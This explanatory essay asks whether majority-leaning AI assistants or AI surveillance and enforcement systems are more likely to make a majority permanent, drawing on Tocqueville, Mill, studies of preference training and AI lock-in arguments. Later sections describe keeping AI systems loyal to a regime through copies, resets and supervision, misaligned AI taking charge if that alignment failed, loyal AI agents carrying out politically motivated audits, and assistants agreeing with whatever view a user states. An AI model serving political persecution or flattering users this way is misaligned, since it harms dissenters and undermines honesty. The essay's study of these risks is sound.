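# Majority-Leaning AI Assistants and AI Suppression of Dissent: Which Could Make a Majority Permanent?

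## Two kinds of AI system and the fear of a permanent majority

In a democracy the majority rules, and minorities accept this partly because majorities change. Governing parties lose elections, and opinions that most people once rejected become ordinary. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it could end this turnover and keep one majority, or its opinions, in place permanently. There are two versions of this fear, about quite different kinds of AI system.

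In a country where most people oppose same-sex marriage, a user might ask a chat assistant whether the law should let two men marry and be told that marriage is between a man and a woman. Millions of others might ask the same question and get much the same reply. Meanwhile, the police might run a program that reads public posts, identifies people who support same-sex marriage and sends their names to an officer. Both systems favour the majority, but the user can argue with the assistant, ask it for the other side's case or close the window, while the people on the police list may not know the program exists and cannot opt out.

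The assistant has a majority-leaning default, meaning that its answers follow what most people prefer when a user has asked for no particular viewpoint. In practice, "most people" may mean most raters, because developers train their models to give answers that human or AI raters like (preference training), and a pool of raters can differ a good deal from the public. The police program is an enforcement system, an AI system that someone uses to identify, silence, restrict or punish people for what they say or organise. Either could affect dissent, which is open disagreement with prevailing opinion or with those in power, including attempts to win others over.

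### What each role lets a system do

The two examples could run on the same underlying model. They differ in deployment role, meaning the job a model has and the powers that go with it. Engineers have long divided automated work in a similar way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In political uses, the first two usually go together as watching, and the other two are deciding and acting. Chat assistants add a fourth role, answering.

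An AI system that answers requests produces text for the person who asked. It can inform or mislead that person, leave out the best argument for an unpopular view, or make the view seem less common than it is. It cannot fine or detain anyone, and it reaches non-users only through its users.

Watching means collecting and sorting information about people, mostly without their asking. A watching system can identify a face at a demonstration or the person behind an anonymous post, and it can map who talks to whom. Watching alone takes nothing from a person, but people who know about it may avoid lawful speech or meetings for fear of punishment, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

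Deciding means using information to choose which post to remove, whose name to put on a list or whose permit to refuse. Acting carries out the decision, for instance by closing an account, freezing a payment or keeping a gate shut. Someone who thinks an assistant's answer is nonsense can ignore it, but if a system freezes their bank account, they lose access to the money whatever they think of the system.

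Watching people and deciding whom to punish are more dangerous together than apart. Marlinspike (2013), a developer of privacy software, pointed out in the essay *We Should All Have Something To Hide* that US federal criminal law runs to roughly 27,000 pages, with perhaps 10,000 administrative regulations on top. A government that held every email and phone record could almost certainly find that any given person had broken some provision, so officials could punish whomever they liked.

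Designers also choose how much a system does by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can mix the levels. The police program above automates the watching and leaves the rest to officers, who may be too few, too busy or too sympathetic to do much with the names. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It ranks AI agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, the most autonomous level. The same model could be set up to need an officer's approval for each arrest or to order arrests while the officer only observes. Capability is therefore a poor guide to the threat, since a mediocre face-matching program that can send a patrol car has more power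 over a dissenter than a brilliant assistant that only answers questions.

### How a minority view becomes a majority view

The stages by which a minority view becomes law show where either system could do harm. People first hold the view privately. Some of them say it aloud, find others who agree and organise. Some try it in practice, where the rest of society can see the results. Eventually enough people vote for it, or for politicians who will enact it.

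Same-sex marriage in the United States went through all of this within a generation. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that 27% of US adults thought it should be legal in 1996, and 71% did in 2022 and 2023. The steps overlapped, since couples in Massachusetts could marry from 2004, years before any state approved same-sex marriage by popular vote. Maine's legislature passed a same-sex marriage law in 2009, but voters rejected it that November by 53% to 47%. Supporters remained free to speak and campaign, and in 2012 voters approved same-sex marriage by the same margin.

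The new majority has not been entirely secure either. By May 2026 support had fallen to 65%, mostly because fewer Republicans were in favor. Gallup, which ran the polls, calls the decline modest, and the latest survey has a margin of error of 4 points. But the share of Americans who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell over the same years, from 71% to 62%, so the decline in support is probably real.

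The two kinds of system could interfere at different points along this path.

| Step | Majority-leaning assistant | Enforcement system |
|---|---|---|
| Held privately | Can make the view less likely to occur to people, or make it look eccentric | Can only guess at it, from reading habits, contacts or purchases |
| Spoken | Can give weak help with making the case; cannot stop anyone from making it | Can delete the post, suspend the account or identify the speaker |
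| Organised | Has little effect, unless organisers rely on it for their work | Can map the group, block its meetings or pick out its leaders for arrest |
| Tried in practice | Can advise against it | Can detect the practice and help to punish it, so that nobody else sees it |
| Voted on | Can colour how voters understand the question | Can help to keep candidates off the ballot and voters at home |

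An assistant has the most influence before a person has a settled opinion. Researchers can test by experiment whether majority-leaning answers pull users towards the same view. Even if they do, the answers would have to sway nearly everyone to stop a dissenting view at its source, because a few stubborn people can carry an idea through its early stages. An enforcement system, by contrast, can leave private opinion alone and act only against the few who speak or organise.

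The fourth step is easy to overlook because debates about dissent are mostly about speech. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society needed more than freedom of opinion. It also needed "experiments of living", in which people act on unusual convictions at their own risk and others judge the outcome. Marlinspike turned this into an argument about policing. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, nobody in the state would ever have seen a same-sex couple, and it is hard to imagine voters coming to support same-sex marriage. The essay makes the same point about cannabis in Colorado and Washington. On this account, perfect enforcement, which means detecting and then preventing or punishing nearly every breach of a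 rule, would stop the law from changing even in a country with complete freedom of speech.

The argument is a thought experiment, and it overlooks that Minnesotans could also look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying lawfully for nine years. Even where a law is perfectly enforced, people can still learn from places that allow what it forbids, as long as the news reaches them. To block the fourth step completely, the same rule would have to apply everywhere, or the authorities would have to keep their citizens from seeing how others live.

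### Tocqueville and Mill on opinion and law

The contrast between pressure from opinion and punishment by the state predates computers. The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States in the early 1830s and left more worried about its public than its government. In *Democracy in America*, he wrote that a king has only physical power, which controls what subjects do but not what they privately want, while the majority has moral power as well. An American who offends the majority keeps his life, his property and his civil rights, but he will never win an election, his neighbours shun him, and those who secretly agree with him stay quiet for fear of the same treatment, until eventually he falls silent too. Tocqueville observed that the Inquisition never managed to stop irreligious books from circulating in Spain, whereas the majority in America had removed people's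 wish to publish them.

He overstated it, since abolitionists were a hated minority in the America he visited and they went on publishing. Slavery ended thirty years after his first volume appeared, though it took a war. His own footnotes also blur the line between opinion and force. In Baltimore in 1812, a mob broke the presses of a newspaper that opposed the war with Britain, took its editors' case away from the magistrates and killed one of the editors, and a jury acquitted the culprits. In Pennsylvania, free Black residents had the right to vote but stayed away from the polls because they expected violence. The social pressure he described worked partly because everyone knew that violence might back it up.

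Tocqueville describes something closer to the modern assistant in his second volume, where he says that the American majority supplies individuals with "ready-made opinions" and so spares them the trouble of forming their own. He attributes this habit to equality. People who think their neighbours no wiser than themselves, he argues, will not defer to any one of them but readily believe the majority, since among equals the truth ought to lie with the greater number. He sees some good in the habit, because nobody can check every belief, and taking most on trust leaves time to examine a few properly. But he worries that the public's authority will grow until it leaves hardly any room for private judgement.

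An assistant with a majority-leaning default is far more like this supply of opinions than like the shunning neighbours. It can give a user the common view, but it does not deny them a job or avoid them in the street.

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill takes up the same theme but distinguishes more sharply between the tyranny of the magistrate, which works through law, and the tyranny of prevailing opinion, which society carries out itself. He considers social tyranny more formidable than many kinds of political oppression because, although its penalties are milder, it "leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. His argument partly supports people who fear majority-leaning assistants more than police systems.

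The second chapter supports the opposite conclusion. Mill argues there that legal persecution usually works, and that the belief that truth always survives it is a pleasant falsehood. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and the authorities put it down each time. After Luther, they rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Persecution failed only where the heretics had become too strong a party. Social intolerance, by contrast, "roots out no opinions". It makes people disguise their views or stop spreading them, but the views survive in small circles. Mill acknowledges that for anyone who depends on others for a living, losing work can suppress opinion as effectively as prison.

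So Mill thinks social pressure reaches deeper into ordinary life, but legal force is better at wiping out a view. The second difference matters more for permanence, because a view that survives in a small circle can still spread later. Mill thought even persecution might not suppress a true opinion forever, because people would generally rediscover it in later ages until it reappeared when circumstances let it grow too strong to suppress.

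### What exactly would be permanent

A permanent majority is a ruling majority, or a set of majority views, that persuasion, elections, exit or revolt can no longer displace. This definition covers three things, and a society can have one without the others.

A group's hold on office is permanent if no rival can remove it, even if the group's beliefs change. A value can also persist while rival parties take turns in government, if they never disagree about it. Tocqueville thought Christian belief persisted this way in America, even though laws there changed easily. Rules can outlast the opinion that produced them. Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2023, and lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced measures calling for a ban, as Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report, but the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still binds the whole country.

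Some permanent rules would protect minorities. For example, a rule that requires elections and lets losers campaign again keeps majorities temporary, so a supporter of democracy would want it to last.

An enforcement system can defend the party, the creed or the constitution, whichever its owner chooses. A majority-leaning assistant mainly affects values, and its effect depends largely on whether its developers keep adjusting it to current opinion. If they do, its answers will change when the majority's opinion changes. Otherwise, it will keep giving the opinions of the year in which they trained it.

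Writers on the long-term future use a related term, lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, say that a feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make lock-in feasible on enormous timescales. Their examples of what an institution could preserve match the three cases above: the wishes of a particular group, reverence for a particular religion, and a requirement that civilisation make its decisions democratically.

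Finnveden and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation have become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition fits the enforcement system, under which people want change and cannot get it. Under the newer definition, a society can also be locked in when nobody prevents change, because hardly anyone will ever want it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of people who have thought long and hard and would still listen to a new argument. A population that had taken its opinions from the same few assistants for generations could look like either from the outside.

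## The view that majority-leaning assistants are themselves the danger

Some researchers think a society could lose most of its dissent without anyone forbidding it. Their argument starts with people who ask a chatbot what they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer, a friend or their own conscience. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) call this delegation when the person acts on the answer with little checking or comparison. They concede that the evidence is too thin to show how common delegation is, since most studies record what people intend or report. But if many people delegate to a few similar systems, their decisions will resemble one another more than their values do.

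Developers are aware of this reach. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that its assistant Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people message it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September 2025 interview that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. He also said he worried most about small choices in how the model behaves, since hundreds of millions of people talk to it (The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025).

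On this view, a majority can become permanent without police because dissent depends on recruits. When a censor forbids something, people learn that there is something to look for, but an assistant that gives only the common view provokes no such curiosity. Users can ask for the other side only if they suspect there is one. A new movement needs people without a settled opinion, and they are the ones an assistant sways most easily. An assistant might therefore remove the wish to dissent, as Tocqueville thought the American majority had.

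### How training turns a lean into near-unanimity

An assistant that mirrored opinion exactly would be a weak threat. If 60% of people preferred answer A and 40% preferred B, it would give B to four users in ten, so the minority view would still be heard. Standard preference training can produce an assistant that gives A much more often than that.

Developers first show raters pairs of answers and record which one each rater prefers. They then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters choose one answer over the other. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The higher β is, the closer the assistant stays to its starting behaviour, even when other answers would score higher.

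Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40. In the statistical model that developers usually use, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the starting model is neutral and gives A and B equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.405/β)).

At β = 1 this comes to 60%, the same as the raters. At β = 10 it is 51%, because the penalty keeps the assistant near its original 50/50 split. At β = 0.1 it is about 98%, because dividing the gap by 0.1 makes it ten times larger, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1. No rater has changed their mind, but A scores slightly better on average and a weak penalty does little to stop the assistant from giving it almost every time.

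*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to three splits of opinion, again with a neutral starting model.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
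| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With no penalty, the assistant would always give the top-rated answer, however narrow its lead. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse".

### What the two-answer example leaves out

The formula gives the end point of training, and developers may stop before they reach it. They also rarely start from a neutral model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the starting model's lean carries through training. If the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, the same 60 to 40 preference at β = 0.1 would raise A to just 37%, so the model would still usually answer B even though most raters prefer A. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero, however strongly raters prefer it.

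Some disagreement among raters is error. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random noise. Sharpening then works like a majority vote that cancels out mistakes, and nobody would want an assistant to give four users in ten the less popular answer to a question about drug doses. But the same procedure also amplifies the majority view in disputes about values, and it can discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants judge answers to 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer had majority support, and a method that picks a single winner would drop all but one of those answers.

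The argument has a larger gap, because A and B need not be the two sides of a dispute. A could set out both sides. Anthropic has Claude give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though businesses that build on the model can switch this off, for instance for debate practice. If raters prefer the balanced reply by 60 to 40, the same arithmetic makes nearly every reply balanced. Millions of people would get the same text, but all of them would read that a minority view exists.

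*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reviews evidence that preference training teaches models to agree with whatever view the user has stated. A declared dissenter may therefore get agreement instead of the majority's opinion. This does little to help a movement recruit undecided people, who have no view to state and get the majority's opinion by default.

Near-unanimity results from how developers train assistants, and they could train them differently. The penalty keeps answers both close to the starting model and varied. Slocum and colleagues give each of these effects its own setting, and with the right value the assistant again gives A 60% of the time. In their tests on a small model, however, quality fell before the answers became fully proportional, so they recommend a setting in between. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes other methods,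 such as training a separate reward model for each segment of the population or adjusting rewards to each user.

### How alike different assistants are

One majority-leaning assistant would matter less if its rivals leaned other ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Models from competing companies sometimes produced the same phrases, and most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

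Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence much weaker than it looks. Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will score as fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity mark that the original study treats as a sign of convergence. Nobody had asked people to answer the same prompts, so there is no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. Still, the original study's same-prompt pairs passed the mark two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and 80.5% of the answers in the new test used the river metaphor. So the models probably do converge, but nobody knows how much more than people would.

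Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, provide better evidence than findings about metaphors, which are far from politics, because they compared the values of models and people. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. Some answers were traditional or religious and others secular, and some stressed security and others self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely around a balanced middle. In English, the 21 models' answers were almost always secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way.

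These results support the claim that models share a default, but they weaken the claim that the default is the majority's. They also show how a default can survive further training. If none of the sample answers to a grieving user mentions faith, for example, raters who would have preferred one that did cannot choose it, and the developer never learns that such raters exist. When the models produced four sample answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%, so the models could express the missing views but rarely did so without being asked.

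The evidence on openly political questions is mixed. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to polish people's social media posts without changing their meaning. The models nudged the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. But *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed on some contested issues and not on others. Only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands, while every model except DeepSeek agreed that China does not respect minority rights.

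### The loop between models and people

Those who argue that assistants could make a majority permanent point to a feedback loop, since a one-off push would not be enough. Models learn from what people write and prefer. People then take opinions from the models, and their new writing and ratings help train the next models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this from model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose the variety of human writing. Developers can fight model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or keeping archives of text from before chatbots, but neither measure makes a person's opinion independent if they took it from an assistant and sincerely wrote it down.

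A toy calculation shows how the loop and the training could reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of people favour A, and in each training cycle 5% of the population adopt whatever opinion the assistant gives them. If the assistant gives A 60% of the time, the split stays the same. If developers retrain it each cycle at β = 0.1, the minority falls from 40% to about 14% after 20 cycles and keeps shrinking. But even a small flow of converts is enough to sustain a minority. If 2% of the majority also switch to B each cycle, because of an argument or an experience, the minority levels off at about 29%.

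*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal version of this view for beliefs that can be true or false. In its model, a group of people estimate an unknown number from repeated, slightly inaccurate measurements. Each would eventually find the right value alone, but they also consult an AI system, which forms its estimate by combining theirs. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own, so they count their evidence twice and become more confident. The AI's next estimate includes this added confidence and passes it on to everyone, and they count it again.

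Whether this runs out of control depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong value. With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

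With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would meet the condition, but Qiu and colleagues caution against concluding that disaster is almost inevitable, since people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Much also depends on whether the AI adds its users' confidence together or averages it. If it averages, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to give the AI's belief more weight than their own, however many users there were. The people in the model also never talk to each other, and they never learn that the AI's belief draws on theirs. An AI system could also be better at discounting recycled reports. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that training models to give such reports less weight cut drift by between 65% and 91% in a short simulation.

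Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions, summarised them and sent the summary back. On all four topics the group converged near one extreme, even where opinion had started evenly divided. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The result shows that the loop can produce convergence among copies of one language model. People may be more stubborn, and Qiu and colleagues found mixed results in the chat logs they examined.

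Tsirtsis and colleagues model a social network in which an AI system edits the posts that people see. People in the model are stubborn, because each person's opinion is a blend of their original view and their neighbours' edited posts. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.4, each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, and people give their original view a weight of 20%. The first edit moves a post by only 0.04, but opinion eventually settles at 0.51, just past the midpoint. The effect is serious because it could turn a losing side into a winning one and would also reach people who never use an assistant. It is also reversible. If the edits stop, opinion in the model returns to 0.4, because people never entirely abandon their original views.

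The loop could also split assistants into two political camps. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose the assistant Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training. In a smaller test, pooling the feedback from all users cut the difference from 32% to 4%. Feedback is therefore most likely to produce a single national default when everyone uses the same assistant or companies train on similar, pooled data.

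### Masley's objection to representing the majority

Some critics object to a majority-leaning default whether or not it lasts. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley contrasts two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs a say in how they are governed and stops any group from imposing its way of life on the others. Homogenising democracy means finding the values that the good majority supposedly holds and pushing everyone else into line. If a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim voted on every new building, its Muslim residents would probably not be allowed to build a mosque.

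Masley thinks the demand that chatbots represent the majority is a homogenising one, and that many who make it would dislike the result. More Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, although some may not know who he was or may confuse him with Thomas Jefferson. Masley is glad that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini differ from the public on this. A chatbot that represented the median American would also express uncertainty about evolution. Masley would prefer that communities with radically different beliefs each have their own powerful model, with no model presented as representing everyone.

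This argument concerns truth and fairness, and it does not claim that a majority-representing model would make the majority permanent. The example counts against that more alarming view, because the leading assistants in it do not follow majority opinion. But it raises the question of who chooses when the majority does not. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, accepts the pluralist criticism of single-target training but proposes a fixed minimum set of objectives that would rule out many preferences people have. If a few companies set that minimum, the resulting default could be wiser than the public's and just as hard for outsiders to change.

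### From influence to permanence

A lopsided default can still change. If opinion reversed to 60 to 40 against A and developers retrained the assistant at β = 0.1, it would give A only 2% of the time. The assistant could make a majority permanent only if it kept the minority from ever growing from 40% to 50%, or if its developers stopped updating it and people went on believing it.

Proponents therefore have to show that the influence lasts and accumulates, which it might not. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that brief conversations with three commercial assistants shifted people's stated values, but the shift had faded by the next task and people's advice did not detectably converge. Proponents also have to show that the influence reaches committed dissenters as well as the undecided. A fall in average disagreement would not establish this.

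The influence would also have to outweigh other sources of opinion. Many people's views on same-sex marriage come from knowing a gay couple, and an assistant's answer does not erase that experience. A war or a recession can still discredit what most people believed the year before. Nearly all the assistants people use would also have to keep leaning the same way for decades, even though a rival could profit from serving those who disagree. The models of feedback assume most of this. Qiu and colleagues leave out conversation between people, and their simulation leaves out new evidence. The models show that a population could lock itself in without coercion if people trusted a shared source enough and had too little other information.

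## The view that enforcement is the real danger

An enforcement system does not need anyone's trust. Writers who consider it the greater danger start from an old weakness of governments, their dependence on the people who work for them.

Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, notes that one percent of East Germans served as informants for the secret police, the Stasi, in addition to its full-time staff. Any of them could have leaked a plan, warned a friend or ignored an order. AI agents that were loyal to whoever trained or prompted them would do none of this. The post imagines a US tax agency with an AI workforce, whose leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Even an agent with good values might carry out its audit, because it would see one taxpayer's file and might not be able to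 tell that someone had picked it for political reasons. A human auditor would work this out from reading the news at home.

The researcher thinks that current models can do, or nearly do, much of the agency's work, so the threat requires neither robots nor genius-level AI. The threat is also limited, since courts could dismiss the cases and voters could remove the leaders who ordered them. But the agency would have no official inside it who could refuse the order or call a journalist.

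According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names four tools that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. Tailored propaganda is close to the fear about majority-leaning assistants, but the other three would be useful even to a government that did not try to persuade anyone.

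### Storing a regime's values and keeping AI loyal to them

*AGI and Lock-in*, first published by Finnveden and colleagues in October 2022, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution store its values without losing any detail and build AI systems that faithfully pursue them. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic power, they argue, it could stop anyone from disrupting it for at least millions of years. They call this a "dominant institution". They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

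Founders have always been able to write down their values, but a text cannot answer questions. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could keep a trained mind that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders, and start a fresh copy whenever a new case arose.

The institution can keep the stored mind intact mostly by making copies. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, that value will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it will be wrong about 0.001% of the time. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake could not destroy them all.

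Ensuring that the AI systems are loyal is harder. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, for three reasons. The institution would need only human-level systems. It could ban competing AI, so its own could be slow and expensive. And its systems' values would only have to be close to the founders', since the alternative is to hand power to later generations who may agree with the founders even less.

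The systems might still drift as they learned about the world. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and test them in simulated crises. If an argument repeatedly made the systems disloyal, the institution could keep them away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

This is the weakest part of the case. A vote among many copies of a model cancels out random drift but not the flaws they share, and an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues are also less certain of this step than of the other two, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a stagnant society on Earth, where AI systems would meet few surprises. They add that if alignment failed, ordinary politics would probably not return, since misaligned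 AI systems might take charge instead.

A regime that lasted two centuries would outlast everyone alive at its founding, so a majority could be permanent in practice even if its AI systems stayed loyal for far less than a million years.

### What ended past regimes

No government has lasted anywhere near that long, so anyone making this argument has to explain why history is a poor guide. *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether four things that have brought states down would still apply.

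Foreigners are the most obvious threat to a regime's survival. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also undermine a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. AI does not remove this threat by itself. Finnveden and colleagues propose a world government or something equally expansive as the answer. They consider this feasible if enough of the world wanted it, which is a demanding political condition.

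Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. AI systems do not age, and the institution could restore them from copies after an accident or an attack. For a permanent majority, the deaths of ordinary citizens matter more than those of leaders, because opinion in a democracy changes partly as one generation replaces another. If AI-driven medicine ended ageing, the old majority might never be replaced.

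New technology can favour new values. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. This effect would end once there was nothing left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think it could end much earlier, because a group with unlimited loyal AI would be so far ahead that no invention could help a powerless faction overtake it. Their argument is more convincing for weapons than for ideas. Protestantism won over princes who already had armies, so it did not need to start with a better army than the Church's. A new idea could not gain power this way if the armies consisted of AI systems that could not be converted.

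That leaves rebellion, where AI would make the most difference. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did their work, there would be no soldiers or police to do either. Rebels without inside help would face a regime with overwhelming force. They could not bring it down with a general strike either, since the same systems would produce its energy and goods without human workers.

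### The cost of one AI watcher per person

To show that such an institution could afford to protect itself, *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme measure of assigning one loyal AI system to watch each person all the time. Renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Together they performed between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second, which is probably about as many as the human brain performs, or more.

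At $10 an hour, one watcher cost $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people, with one watcher for each, would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced in 2022. There were also only enough chips for a few million watchers.

The estimate therefore relies on falling prices. The cost of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, a watcher would cost $14,600 a year after one decade and about $2,400 after two. At the fastest rate, it would cost $292 a year after one decade. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to speed up technical progress and make the world much richer. On those assumptions, they conclude that constant surveillance of everyone would take only a small fraction of what the economy could produce.

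Marlinspike's essay *We Should All Have Something To Hide* explains why this would be such a break with the past. The police once had to assign an officer to follow each suspect, so tracking everybody would have taken as many officers as people. But a regime would rarely want to track everybody, and a few million watchers could cover the organisers and candidates in a large country. Finnveden and colleagues themselves think that one watcher per person is far more than stability would require. A dominant institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

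### Free speech and elections under a dominant institution

That list includes little about controlling ideas. Authoritarian governments censor because an idea can spread to the people they rely on. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime that relied only on securely loyal AI systems would have little or no reason to care what everyone else believed.

Finnveden and colleagues allow two partial exceptions, though they think neither is likely to be a problem. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, in which case the institution would have to stop those arguments from becoming common. The institution might also want to suppress knowledge of particular technologies, such as a better form of AI than its own.

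They also point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. It could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as elections or moral reflection, and they think a society might do well to choose this.

A critic in such a society could publish, march and win over nine people in ten. Whether this new majority could then govern would depend on the values the institution had stored. If its AI systems enforced election results, the new majority would take office, and they would protect it from a coup by the old one. If they enforced a creed, the new majority could only keep talking. Free speech would therefore be poor evidence that a majority was temporary.

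This applies only once a regime is secure. Until then, it would still depend on human officers, programmers and taxpayers, and would have the usual reasons to silence people who might turn them against it. It would use AI censorship mainly at this earlier stage, when dissent can still succeed.

### From feasible to likely

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which argues that someone is fairly likely to attempt this within our lifetimes. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent and describes four steps it could take:

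1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI the power to do so. It could run the country itself, or every military and police AI could obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the AGIs that enforce the constitution have kept to their goals as they learned.

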